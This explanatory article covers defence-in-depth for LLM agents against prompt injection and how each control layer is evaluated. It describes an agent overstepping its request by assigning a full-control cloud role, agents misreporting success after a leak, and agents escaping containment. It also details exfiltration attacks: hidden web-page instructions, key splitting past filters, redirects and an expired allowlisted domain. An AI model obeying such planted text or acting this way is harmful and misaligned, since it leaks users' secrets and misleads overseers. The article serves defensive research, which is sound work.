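# Layered security controls for LLM agents and how to evaluate each layer

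## LLM agents, prompt injection and the controls placed around them

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts through tools such as email, files, a web browser or a shell. An agent works towards a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question in one pass. It gathers material, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and chooses again. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides this loop into eight stages that run from perception and retrieval through planning and action selection to execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these stages.

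Access to tools also makes an agent worth attacking. Text that would only make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent send a payment, delete a file or leak a password. Developers therefore surround agents with several security controls, or layers, each acting at a specific point between the content the agent receives and the effects of its actions. This arrangement is hard to evaluate because an attack that one layer stops never reaches the next.

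### Why an agent confuses data with instructions

Before each step, the software around the model assembles the context, a single sequence of text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. The model uses this whole sequence to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection because they ensure that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. An LLM has no internal distinction between instructions and data for a similar remedy to enforce, so David C concludes that developers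 may never be able to eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for its user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The attacker needs no access to the system. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from classical security, where a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority.

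### A web page that asks for a secret

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from eBay, tests an attack in which a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software fetches the page and adds its title, description and text to the context. That material includes an instruction, worded as a routine technical requirement, to send a secret key stored in the context to an outside address. The model proposes a web request that carries the key, the tool executes it, and the user receives an ordinary summary.

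The researchers ran 480 trials, 30 for each of 16 combinations of where the instruction was placed, how the page reached the agent and whether the agent sent the key whole or in pieces. In 423 trials (88.1%) at least one request reached the attacker's address. In 95% of the successful attacks the agent's reply to the user was harmless, so a filter that examined only the reply would have missed them. On 120 benign pages the agent never contacted the attacker's address.

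These figures come from one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with a minimal system prompt and the key in plain view. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because a determined attacker could improve on their simple injected texts. But they also describe the set-up as favourable to the attacker, so the success rate against agents in commercial use could be higher or lower than 88%.

### Defence in depth

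The usual response to an unreliable safeguard is to add others. Shahriar and colleagues found that no single defence strategy was robust across scalability, resistance to attack, overhead and coverage. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a systematization of research on attacks against agents, calls layered defence mandatory for the same reason.

Layered defense is much older than LLMs. A 2000 US Joint Staff brochure on protecting military networks traced it to the medieval castle, which gained barriers such as a second curtain wall and a wet ditch over two centuries. Nuclear engineers had by then made it a doctrine of reactor safety, set out in INSAG-3 (1988). The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes consecutive levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before harm occurred. The doctrine assumes that each layer works on its own, which the IAEA considers necessary,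 and that the layers fail on different attacks. The Joint Staff warned that repeating one method on successive barriers may not stop a variety of attacks, and the US National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth* requires each mechanism to present "unique obstacles" to the adversary. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) specified that each layer should be strongest against the threats most likely to penetrate the others, though they doubted that real components often fail independently.

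### The layers along the path

The attack in the example enters as text, becomes a decision of the model, then a tool call, then network traffic, and a different control has a chance to stop it at each stage. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a single-author preprint, takes the most pessimistic view of cross-layer protection, with a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. Chu's layers are parts of the agent's architecture, such as memory and tool execution, and the theorem concerns attacks confined to one part, unlike the attack in the example.

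Software can first intervene as the page enters the context, by labeling it as outside material. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) lists two such methods. Spotlighting marks outside text with delimiters, inserted markers or encodings, and StruQ gives instructions and data separate channels. A label records where text came from, not whether it is malicious, and it blocks nothing because its effect depends entirely on how the model responds to it. When Lan and colleagues wrapped the page in tags with a warning that the contents were untrusted, the attack still succeeded in all 30 runs. A stricter system prompt reduced success to 66.7%, and the two measures together reduced it to 56.7%. David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking made injection harder, so the failure of the tags may reflect the one small model tested more than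 labels in general.

An input detector examines the page before the model acts on it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes "semantic firewalls", small fine-tuned models that classify the intent of each incoming segment and flag text that contains instructions where it should only provide context. The system can then delete the suspect passage or quarantine the whole segment. The detector's input includes the text but not what the agent will later do with it. Legitimate pages also contain instructions, and installation guides consist mostly of them. Lists of forbidden phrases are less effective than intent classifiers because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

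If the instruction passes the detector, the model may still decline to follow it. The model has more information than any other automated layer, since the user's request, the page and the key are all in its context, but it has no reliable evidence of who wrote which part. Developers try to make up for this in training. *AgentSys* (2026) describes methods, such as SecAlign, that teach a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any inside retrieved content. The same paper warns that models become more susceptible to injection as their reasoning and instruction following improve. Lan and colleagues make the same argument but did not test a larger model. They add that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, because the attacker presents the malicious step as part of a legitimate task.

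Once the model proposes a web request, controls can judge the action as well as the text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes checks that compare a proposed tool call with the user's task, policies that a second LLM writes from the user's request, and controls that keep untrusted data away from dangerous operations. If the user asked for a summary of a page, a check against the task has good grounds to stop a request that sends a key to an unknown address. Unless the system tracks which inputs influenced the call, though, a request that the page induced looks the same as one that the user wanted. A call can also be harmful because of what its arguments mean. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that output filters for agents that run code do not account for harmful behaviour in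 syntactically valid programs.

Permissions determine which tools, files and credentials the agent may use, and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, limits what those programs can touch. Both restrict access to resources without information about the purpose of a request. An agent that is allowed to browse the web is therefore also allowed to make the request that carries the key, and, as Lan and colleagues observe, the tool is then behaving as its designers intended. Stricter permissions would help. David C recommends a rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party. Under this rule the agent would lose either the key or the ability to send it as soon as it read the page, but it could then no longer do legitimate work that needs both.

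An egress filter inspects outgoing requests by destination or content. In the eBay tests, an allowlist of four domains blocked every request to the attacker, even though the model attempted one in all 30 runs. The researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's address well outside the list. A destination rule cannot distinguish a leak from normal traffic when both go to a permitted domain, and Lan and colleagues name compromised legitimate sites and open redirects as possible routes for an attacker. Content rules are weaker when data is split across requests. When the key was sent in pieces, the share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%, so a filter that examines requests one at a time has much less to detect.

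The same tests included two content filters, one for keywords and one for random-looking strings, and no data escaped under either. However, attempts by the model also fell, from 100% of runs to 23.3% and 0%, and a check on outgoing requests should not change how many requests the model proposes. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is active, but they do not explain how it would detect the monitoring. This unexplained drop makes the figures unsafe to use as catch rates.

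Human approval can come at any point before the request leaves. The user knows what they asked for, while the software can only infer it. But the user sees only what the approval prompt displays, and has little basis for judging a request described as a connectivity check. Lan and colleagues point out that asking about every request would also remove much of the benefit of automation. The four-level autonomy scale that Shahriar and colleagues use reflects this compromise. At the third level, a person approves critical steps, and at the fourth, the agent works from start to finish with little or no human intervention.

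### Fixed and probabilistic controls

An allowlist is a deterministic control. It applies a set rule outside the model, so it allows or blocks the same address every time, however persuasive the page is. A semantic detector, which classifies content or actions as malicious based on their meaning, is probabilistic, and so is the model's own refusal. Their results can change with the wording, so an attacker can rephrase the instruction and try again. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, rather than just trying to keep malicious content away from the LLM.

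Some controls depend on both fixed rules and a model. Software can attach a label by rule, but the label has an effect only if it changes what the model does. When an LLM writes a tool policy for each task, the policy may be strictly enforced even if it is wrong.

A fixed control can still fail unpredictably. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a faulty program fails every time the same conditions recur, but its failures in use are still probabilistic because nobody can predict when those conditions will next arise. Similarly, an allowlist with a gap fails every time an attacker uses the gap, and the owner does not know when that will be.

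### Measuring attacks, catches and costs

Suppose testers send 100 attacks through an input detector, the model and an egress filter, in that order. The detector stops 60. The model does not follow 20 of the remaining 40, and the filter stops 19 of the remaining 20, so one attack succeeds.

| Measure | Formula | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | attacks that achieve their goal ÷ all attack attempts | 1% |
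| Conditional catch rate | attacks the layer stops ÷ attacks that reach the layer | detector 60%, model 50%, filter 95% |
| Standalone catch rate | attacks the layer would flag if no other layer acted ÷ all test attacks | detector 60%, others unknown |
| False-positive rate | legitimate items the layer flags or blocks ÷ all legitimate items it handles | requires legitimate traffic |
| Utility | legitimate tasks the agent completes correctly with the controls on ÷ all legitimate tasks | requires legitimate tasks |

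The ASR is the product of the shares that each layer lets through: (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.01. This holds exactly for conditional catch rates, but for standalone rates it is guaranteed only if the layers fail independently.

The eBay study reports ASR as P(egress), the share of runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server. It also reports P(tool), the share of runs with at least one tool call. Its false positive rate of zero means that the agent never contacted the attacker on the 120 benign pages, which is a check on the measurement method. The study compared defences only on attacks, so it doesn't show how much legitimate traffic the allowlist would have blocked. This matters because an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Littlewood and Strigini described the same trade-off for intrusion detectors: when any one alarm is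 enough to signal an attack, adding a detector can only increase coverage, but it also brings more false alarms and higher running costs.

### The questions in dispute

Researchers have yet to settle whether designers should rely mainly on egress filters and other fixed controls, or whether semantic detectors catch attacks that no fixed rule can describe. It is also unclear whether one attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system is enough, since a strong last control can hide whether the earlier ones work. Two other open questions are whether the layers miss the same attacks and whether testers can tell which layer stopped an attack. On the last question, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) proposes recording every exchange between the agent software and the model at a gateway that neither the agent nor the attacker controls, so that testers can attribute a failure to the software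 or the model. There is still little agreement on what to report for each layer, and Shahriar and colleagues found a lack of universally comparable metrics beyond ASR.

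## The case for relying on egress filters and other fixed controls

Many security engineers assume that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction whatever its developers do, and conclude that safety must depend on rules the model cannot change. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, writes that "the injection isn't the breach; the action is." In the eBay study, the planted text caused harm only when a request carrying the key left the machine. Software outside the model could have blocked that request without judging the text behind it.

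Fixed controls can enforce rules that have a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, without having to settle the open-ended question of whether a passage hides a malicious instruction. In O'Reilly's example, a purchasing agent proposes to approve a $1.2 million invoice against a $50,000 limit, and a short piece of conventional code rejects the call regardless of what the agent has read. The code has to be conventional because a second LLM acting as judge would be open to the same manipulation as the first.

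The case for fixed controls is stronger when attackers can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, on coding tasks. Attackers who adjusted their injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, whereas a fixed rule produces the same result for the hundredth identical request as for the first. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that an agent can complete an unintended action before a person can intervene, which also favours controls that apply before an action over alarms that follow it.

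### How an egress filter decides

An egress filter applies this reasoning to network traffic. It runs several checks on each outgoing request, in an order that varies between products. The request in the eBay attack was a web address with the key attached, and some checks are more likely than others to stop it.

A default-deny policy blocks every outbound connection that no rule permits, so the operator does not need to know the attacker's address in advance. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats egress control as mandatory. Egress control prevents data from being sent to arbitrary sites and blocks reverse shells, which are connections from inside the machine that give an attacker a command line there. Software inside the agent's application can check a tool call before it runs, but cannot control a separate program that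 the tool then starts. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing the restrictions through the operating system, which covers every process.

Before a program can connect to a domain, it asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server to turn the domain name into a numeric address. This lookup is itself outgoing traffic, and an attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain can read any data placed in the name. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, but a resolver must also refuse unknown names, because forwarding every query would still deliver the data. The returned address also needs to be checked. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking the machine's own address, private network ranges, administrative services and the metadata endpoints from which cloud programs can obtain credentials, unless the agent has a clear need for them. This stops an attacker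 from using an agent inside a network to reach machines that outsiders cannot.

Web traffic then goes to a proxy, a server that makes the request on the agent's behalf. If the proxy is the only way out of the network, a program that ignores it cannot connect. The proxy can also filter by full domain name, while a simple firewall can filter only by numeric address and port, and many unrelated websites can share one address.

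The proxy compares the domain with an allowlist, and this check stops the stolen key. The eBay list held three company domains and example.com and required an exact match, so it would block an unlisted subdomain of a listed site. The check's value depends on careful matching, as Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) found in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* for the related problem of checking tool calls. They collected 33 disguised calls that would achieve an attacker's goal, some using addresses that resembled a permitted one. A plain list of permitted tools admitted 27 of them, simple checks on the arguments admitted 18, hardened checks admitted 6, and rules that tied each permission to the user's task admitted 1.

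A permitted site can respond with a redirect, which tells the program to fetch a different address. The filter has to check each new address against the allowlist. If it checks only the first, an attacker can use an open redirect on a permitted site to send the request to an address that isn't on the list.

Content inspection checks what a request contains, even when its destination is acceptable. The eBay keyword filter looked for strings such as "api_key" and "password". The entropy filter looked for values that resemble random text, and blocked those longer than ten characters with Shannon entropy above 4 bits. Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of the value's characters that are c. The sample key in the eBay paper, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has an entropy of about 3.85 bits, so the entropy filter would let the whole key through, although the keyword filter should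 catch it. Four-character fragments of the key would pass both filters, because they are too short for the entropy rule and contain no keyword. Content inspection is therefore better at stopping accidental leaks than deliberate ones. It also requires readable text, so the filter must either run before the tool encrypts the request or decrypt the traffic at the proxy.

### The Silent Egress experiments

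The eBay study provides the most direct measurements. In its main runs, which used no defences, the probability of a leak was 0.88 when the agent fetched the malicious page directly and 0.89 when it arrived through redirects. The position of the instruction also made little difference. With direct delivery and the key sent whole, the attack succeeded in every run when the instruction was in the page's title, body or link text, and in 96.7% of runs when it was in the description. Splitting the key reduced the attack's success more. Averaged over the eight configurations of each kind, the attack succeeded in about 99% of runs with the key whole and 77% with the key in pieces. The agent did not leak the key on benign pages, which confirms that the planted instructions caused the leaks.

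For split keys, Lan and colleagues report sensitive data within the first three requests in 15.8% of runs, but within the first request alone in 26.3%. Under their definition the three-request figure cannot be lower, so one of these secondary figures is wrong or mislabelled. The error does not affect the leak probabilities, which come from a separate count of requests at the attacker's server.

A further 270 runs compared defences, 30 under each of nine conditions, using an instruction in the page body and the key sent whole.

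| Condition | Runs in which the model attempted a leak | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside content | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

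The allowlist row is the study's best evidence for fixed controls, even though the researchers chose an attacker's domain well outside the list. It confirms that the rule works regardless of what the model does, whereas every attempt became a leak under the measures that only changed the prompt. The experiment did not address how often a real attacker could find a permitted route.

The "redirect detection" control that Lan and colleagues tested is misleadingly named. They recommend checking every hop of a redirect, but this control is a list of suspicious patterns: bare numeric addresses, eight domain endings, and web paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". The attacker's address in their published example has the path "/collect", so the rule was well suited to catching it. An attacker could avoid the rule by renaming the path.

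### The experience of red teams and the advice of 2026

The NVIDIA AI Red Team reaches a similar conclusion in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of assessments of agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Four weaknesses recurred: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no egress controls, and secrets stored in plain text. Developers most often relied on a system prompt that told the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The testers reliably defeated these controls, in many cases just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system.

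Tight egress controls denied the testers a direct connection to the machine, so they had to do everything through the agent. That meant getting past output filters and restarting sessions when the agent began to refuse. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, but they often obtained credentials anyway, because the agent could read secrets in its own environment and print them in the chat window, which the operator needed to leave open. NVIDIA addresses this with another fixed control, keeping long-lived secrets where the agent cannot reach them.

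The same NVIDIA team considers lists of permitted commands a weak defence, although they are as deterministic as lists of permitted domains. A coding agent must be able to install packages and run tests, and either command can execute an attacker's code. A fixed rule protects by limiting what the agent can do, so one that permits a lot may offer very little protection. NVIDIA gives no success rates or number of agents tested, and its recommended remedies include its own sandbox product, so these findings are expert opinion rather than measurement.

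In 2026 guidance, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They consider default deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for agents. For confidential records, they recommend that the database apply the user's own permissions before any text reaches the model, so that a manipulated agent has no records to reveal beyond those the user may see. They list blocking egress as one of four containment steps after something has gone wrong, alongside revoking credentials, disabling tools and restricting data. The fixed controls they rely on most therefore act earlier than egress blocking does. AWS sells a gateway that applies default-deny rules to every tool call, which gives it a commercial interest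 in the advice.

### A permitted destination in the wrong hands

An allowlist can work exactly as written and still let data out. Researchers at Noma Security demonstrated this in 2025 against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes their account at length. An outsider could submit a public sales-enquiry form with instructions hidden in its description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions along with the employee's. It retrieved customer data and generated a request for an image whose address contained the data.

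Salesforce already had a fixed control for this situation, a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load material. Noma considered the leak impossible without a way around that policy. Noma's researchers found that the registration of one domain on the list had expired, which they said created "a trusted exfiltration channel". The domain cost as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Willison's *ForcedLeak* reports that the researchers bought it and received the data in their own server logs. They had reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce began enforcing a new list of trusted addresses on 8 September.

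Defenders of fixed controls can point out that Salesforce responded to a failed allowlist with better allowlists. It recovered the domain, corrected the old list and added an allowlist for the links that its agents generate. Anyone can check whether a domain's registration has lapsed, and renewing it closes that gap completely. Aljumaily and colleagues say the main attraction of fixed rules is that they replace an unstable question about the model's behaviour with the questions of whether the policy and the code are right. But somebody must keep checking the policy and the code, and renewing a domain does nothing about a legitimate site that an attacker has taken over. Noma recommended checking incoming text for injections as well as enforcing the new list.

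### Harm that never crosses the boundary

Some attacks send nothing to a forbidden address. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* gives the network layer only a small role against malicious database commands, scripts that run in a user's browser and requests for another user's records. An agent could also delete files or pay the wrong supplier through the company's usual bank. Even where network restrictions apply, they have not always worked. In 2026, agents at AI laboratories got past restrictions meant to contain them.

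The usual reply is to put fixed rules on tool calls as well as on the network. In O'Reilly's scheme, a model can read an email and extract the amount to pay, and conventional code then checks that amount against the spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and the balance in the company's records. This works only if the action arrives as a structured call with named values. If the agent produces free text, another model has to interpret it, which brings back the uncertainty. O'Reilly concedes that some decisions, such as whether an email is phishing, have no structure to check. For those, it would still rely on the model's judgement but limit the damage by making actions reversible and requiring human review above a threshold.

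Legitimate tasks that depend on untrusted content are harder still. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The email is supposed to influence the action, so a rule that blocks all influence from outside text also blocks the task. Lan and colleagues propose taint tracking, in which software marks web content on arrival and passes the mark to any tool argument that the content affects. A four-character fragment of a key would then be suspicious because of its origin, even if it looked harmless. But Narisetty and colleagues explain that software with access only to a tool's inputs and outputs cannot follow how text influenced an argument inside the model. Asking the user to approve each doubtful action avoids this problem, but frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading.

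### Do fixed controls survive an attacker who adapts?

Narisetty and colleagues also question the evidence for these controls. Several systems that enforce rules outside the model have reported attack success rates near zero, but mostly on benchmarks whose attacks predate the defence. Researchers once trusted detectors and specially trained models on similar evidence, until adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested. Narisetty and colleagues claim in their abstract that every system that enforces rules outside the model has been validated only on fixed attacks. They qualify this in the body of the paper, noting that the developers of one system, Progent, had already tried adaptive attacks and that some of the others had been re-examined on a benchmark called AgentDyn.

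Progent uses a deterministic check to test each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, but an LLM writes those rules for each task and can loosen them in response to what the tools return. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at this LLM. They disguised the malicious action as a routine step that had already been authorised, hoping the LLM would add it to the permitted actions. They ran both the agent and the rule-writer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. They ran the test three times, on eight user tasks in each of three applications from the AgentDojo benchmark.

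| Application | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | ASR, Progent with adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced the mean attack success rate about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. This is encouraging but weak evidence of robustness, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. The researchers suspect that their gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the success rate rose by 1.8 points. They dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either of the deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). They did not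 try attacks optimised by computer against the defence, or attacks that use only permitted actions, which fixed rules are least able to stop. The results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds its products on this type of defence.

### What the rules cost

Progent reduced mean utility from 45.2% to 27.1% and increased the number of model calls per task about 15-fold. The case for it is weakest in the workspace results. No attack there succeeded even without a defence, because the model did not follow the injections on tasks that mostly involved reading. Progent still halved the share of tasks that the agent completed.

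Losses were smaller in other systems. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which separates the user's plan from untrusted data, solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Aljumaily and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B completed 99% of benign tasks with or without their strictest rules. The much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 50% to 71% with the rules, because they blocked unauthorised actions that the model was taking by mistake.

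The source of the rules probably explains much of this difference. A small LLM wrote Progent's rules as it went along, while Aljumaily and colleagues designed both the rules and the 13 tasks. An organisation with one narrow agent can also design rules around that agent's tasks. O'Reilly acknowledges that this is much harder for a general agent, which may summarise a file, run code and query company data in a single session. For such agents, O'Reilly suggests granting permission for each action as the need arises. Missing rules also increased harm in a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, in which a compromised model tried every available attack. Average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 with a complete policy, 1.62 with 80% of the rules in place and 5.32 with 40%.

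Even a complete policy let some attacks through. In tests with real models, Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. Under the strictest rules, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%, but the attacks succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. All the successes came from a single task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attacker induced it to write a false one. The tool, the file and the format were all legitimate, so further checks on the call could not have helped. Marking outside content and using a detector that judged the meaning of incoming text stopped these attacks on the larger model, though the researchers tested this combination only against a fixed set of attacks.

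## The case for semantic detectors

The false status report in the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues broke no rule, and only its meaning was wrong. When the tool and the destination are both permitted, a control can detect such an attack only by evaluating meaning. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, gives another example, in which an injected instruction makes an agent report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500 without any extra tool call.

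Whether a sentence is an attack can depend on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only part of the content if the user wants a summary. Rules based on the source of the text can limit the damage, but Chang and colleagues think that insider threats and mislabelled sources still require a classifier.

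A detector can also act earlier than an egress filter. If it removes a malicious instruction on arrival, it prevents the hijacking, whereas a filter blocks one consequence and leaves the hijacked agent free to try another. The detector can then show the operator which page or email carried the attack, which the agent may not report. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), a single-author study of controls on tool calls, recorded one successful attack on a frontier model, and the agent told the user only that the task had succeeded. An egress log records blocked connections but does not flag a leak through a permitted domain.

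### Scoring incoming content

Most input detectors are small language models fine-tuned on examples labelled benign or malicious. When a tool returns a page or a record, the system splits the text into pieces short enough for the detector, which gives each piece a score between 0 and 1. If a score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, the system responds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the system deleted the flagged sentences and passed the rest to the agent. Other systems drop the whole output or stop the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a warning to its context and continues, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

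The classifier usually receives the text without the user's request, so it cannot settle cases that depend on that request, like the report to be sent. It estimates how closely a passage resembles the injections in its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks to measure how much this reliance on training data matters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in tool outputs from AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

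PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, another collection, but as short prompts. This did not help PIGuard detect the same attacks inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 there, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses.

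### Comparing an action with the request

The other main kind of detector is a second model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading files. The software pauses any other action and sends the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning through a list of forbidden actions, its exceptions and what the user has authorised. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

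This comparison can catch mistakes as well as attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee's request for read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the assignment because the role did not match the request.

Anthropic leaves tool outputs out of the reviewer's input so that planted text cannot reach it directly. If a file tells the agent to post its stored secrets to an outside address, the reviewer can object to the post without reading the file. However, it cannot check where a value came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead gives its judge short excerpts from the untrusted text, along with the request, the proposed call, the origin of each argument and some recent calls. In its example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the file contains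 an account number that the agent has never used. The judge allows a value that comes from ordinary descriptive content and blocks one that comes from a passage giving orders. By that rule, a fraudulent account number written as a normal line of the bill would probably pass.

### What the threshold trades

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate content. Liu's tests of PIGuard on AgentDojo and Anthropic's tests of its action classifier show how steep this tradeoff can be. In Anthropic's tests, adding the reasoning stage has a similar effect to raising a threshold.

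| Detector | Setting | Attacks or dangerous actions missed | Legitimate items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | default threshold | about 26% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard | threshold set for 1% false positives | 97.9% | 1% |
| Claude Code classifier | first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code classifier | both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but had only 52 real dangerous actions to measure misses. In those 52 cases, the agent had overstepped its instructions without any attacker. The miss rate was 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

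Changing a detector's threshold only trades missed injections against false positives. Training determines how good that trade-off is, and some detectors offer a much better one than PIGuard. With false positives held at 1%, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Both Horizon-Labs and another recent detector, Wolf Defender, flagged less than 1% of clean outputs at their default settings. But on BIPIA, Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of injections and Wolf Defender 3.5%. Nearly every detector missed most injections that contained a harmless but unrelated request. Liu regards these catch rates as upper bounds because the attacks came from public benchmarks and were not adaptive.

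Choosing the threshold is itself a source of error. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold on 100 benign queries so that at most 1%, or one query, raises an alarm. A detector that passes this test could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 5%. A threshold that suits ordinary prose can also fail on tool outputs. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of clean AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of clean τ-bench outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

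### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce mostly false alarms, because legitimate content greatly outnumbers attacks. Suppose that an agent reads 100,000 tool outputs, of which 100 contain an injection, and that a detector catches 80% of injections while flagging 1% of legitimate outputs. It raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 7.4% of its alarms are real. If π is the share of outputs that contain attacks, t the standalone catch rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

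share of alarms that are real = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

With t fixed at 80%, the result depends heavily on the other two quantities.

| Outputs that contain an attack | Real alarms, 1% false positives | Real alarms, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 89.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because a real detector would catch fewer attacks at the stricter setting. The problem doesn't show up in benchmarks, because they include far more attacks than an agent would normally encounter. In Liu's main AgentDojo set, 432 of 1,017 outputs contained injections, and at that rate 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

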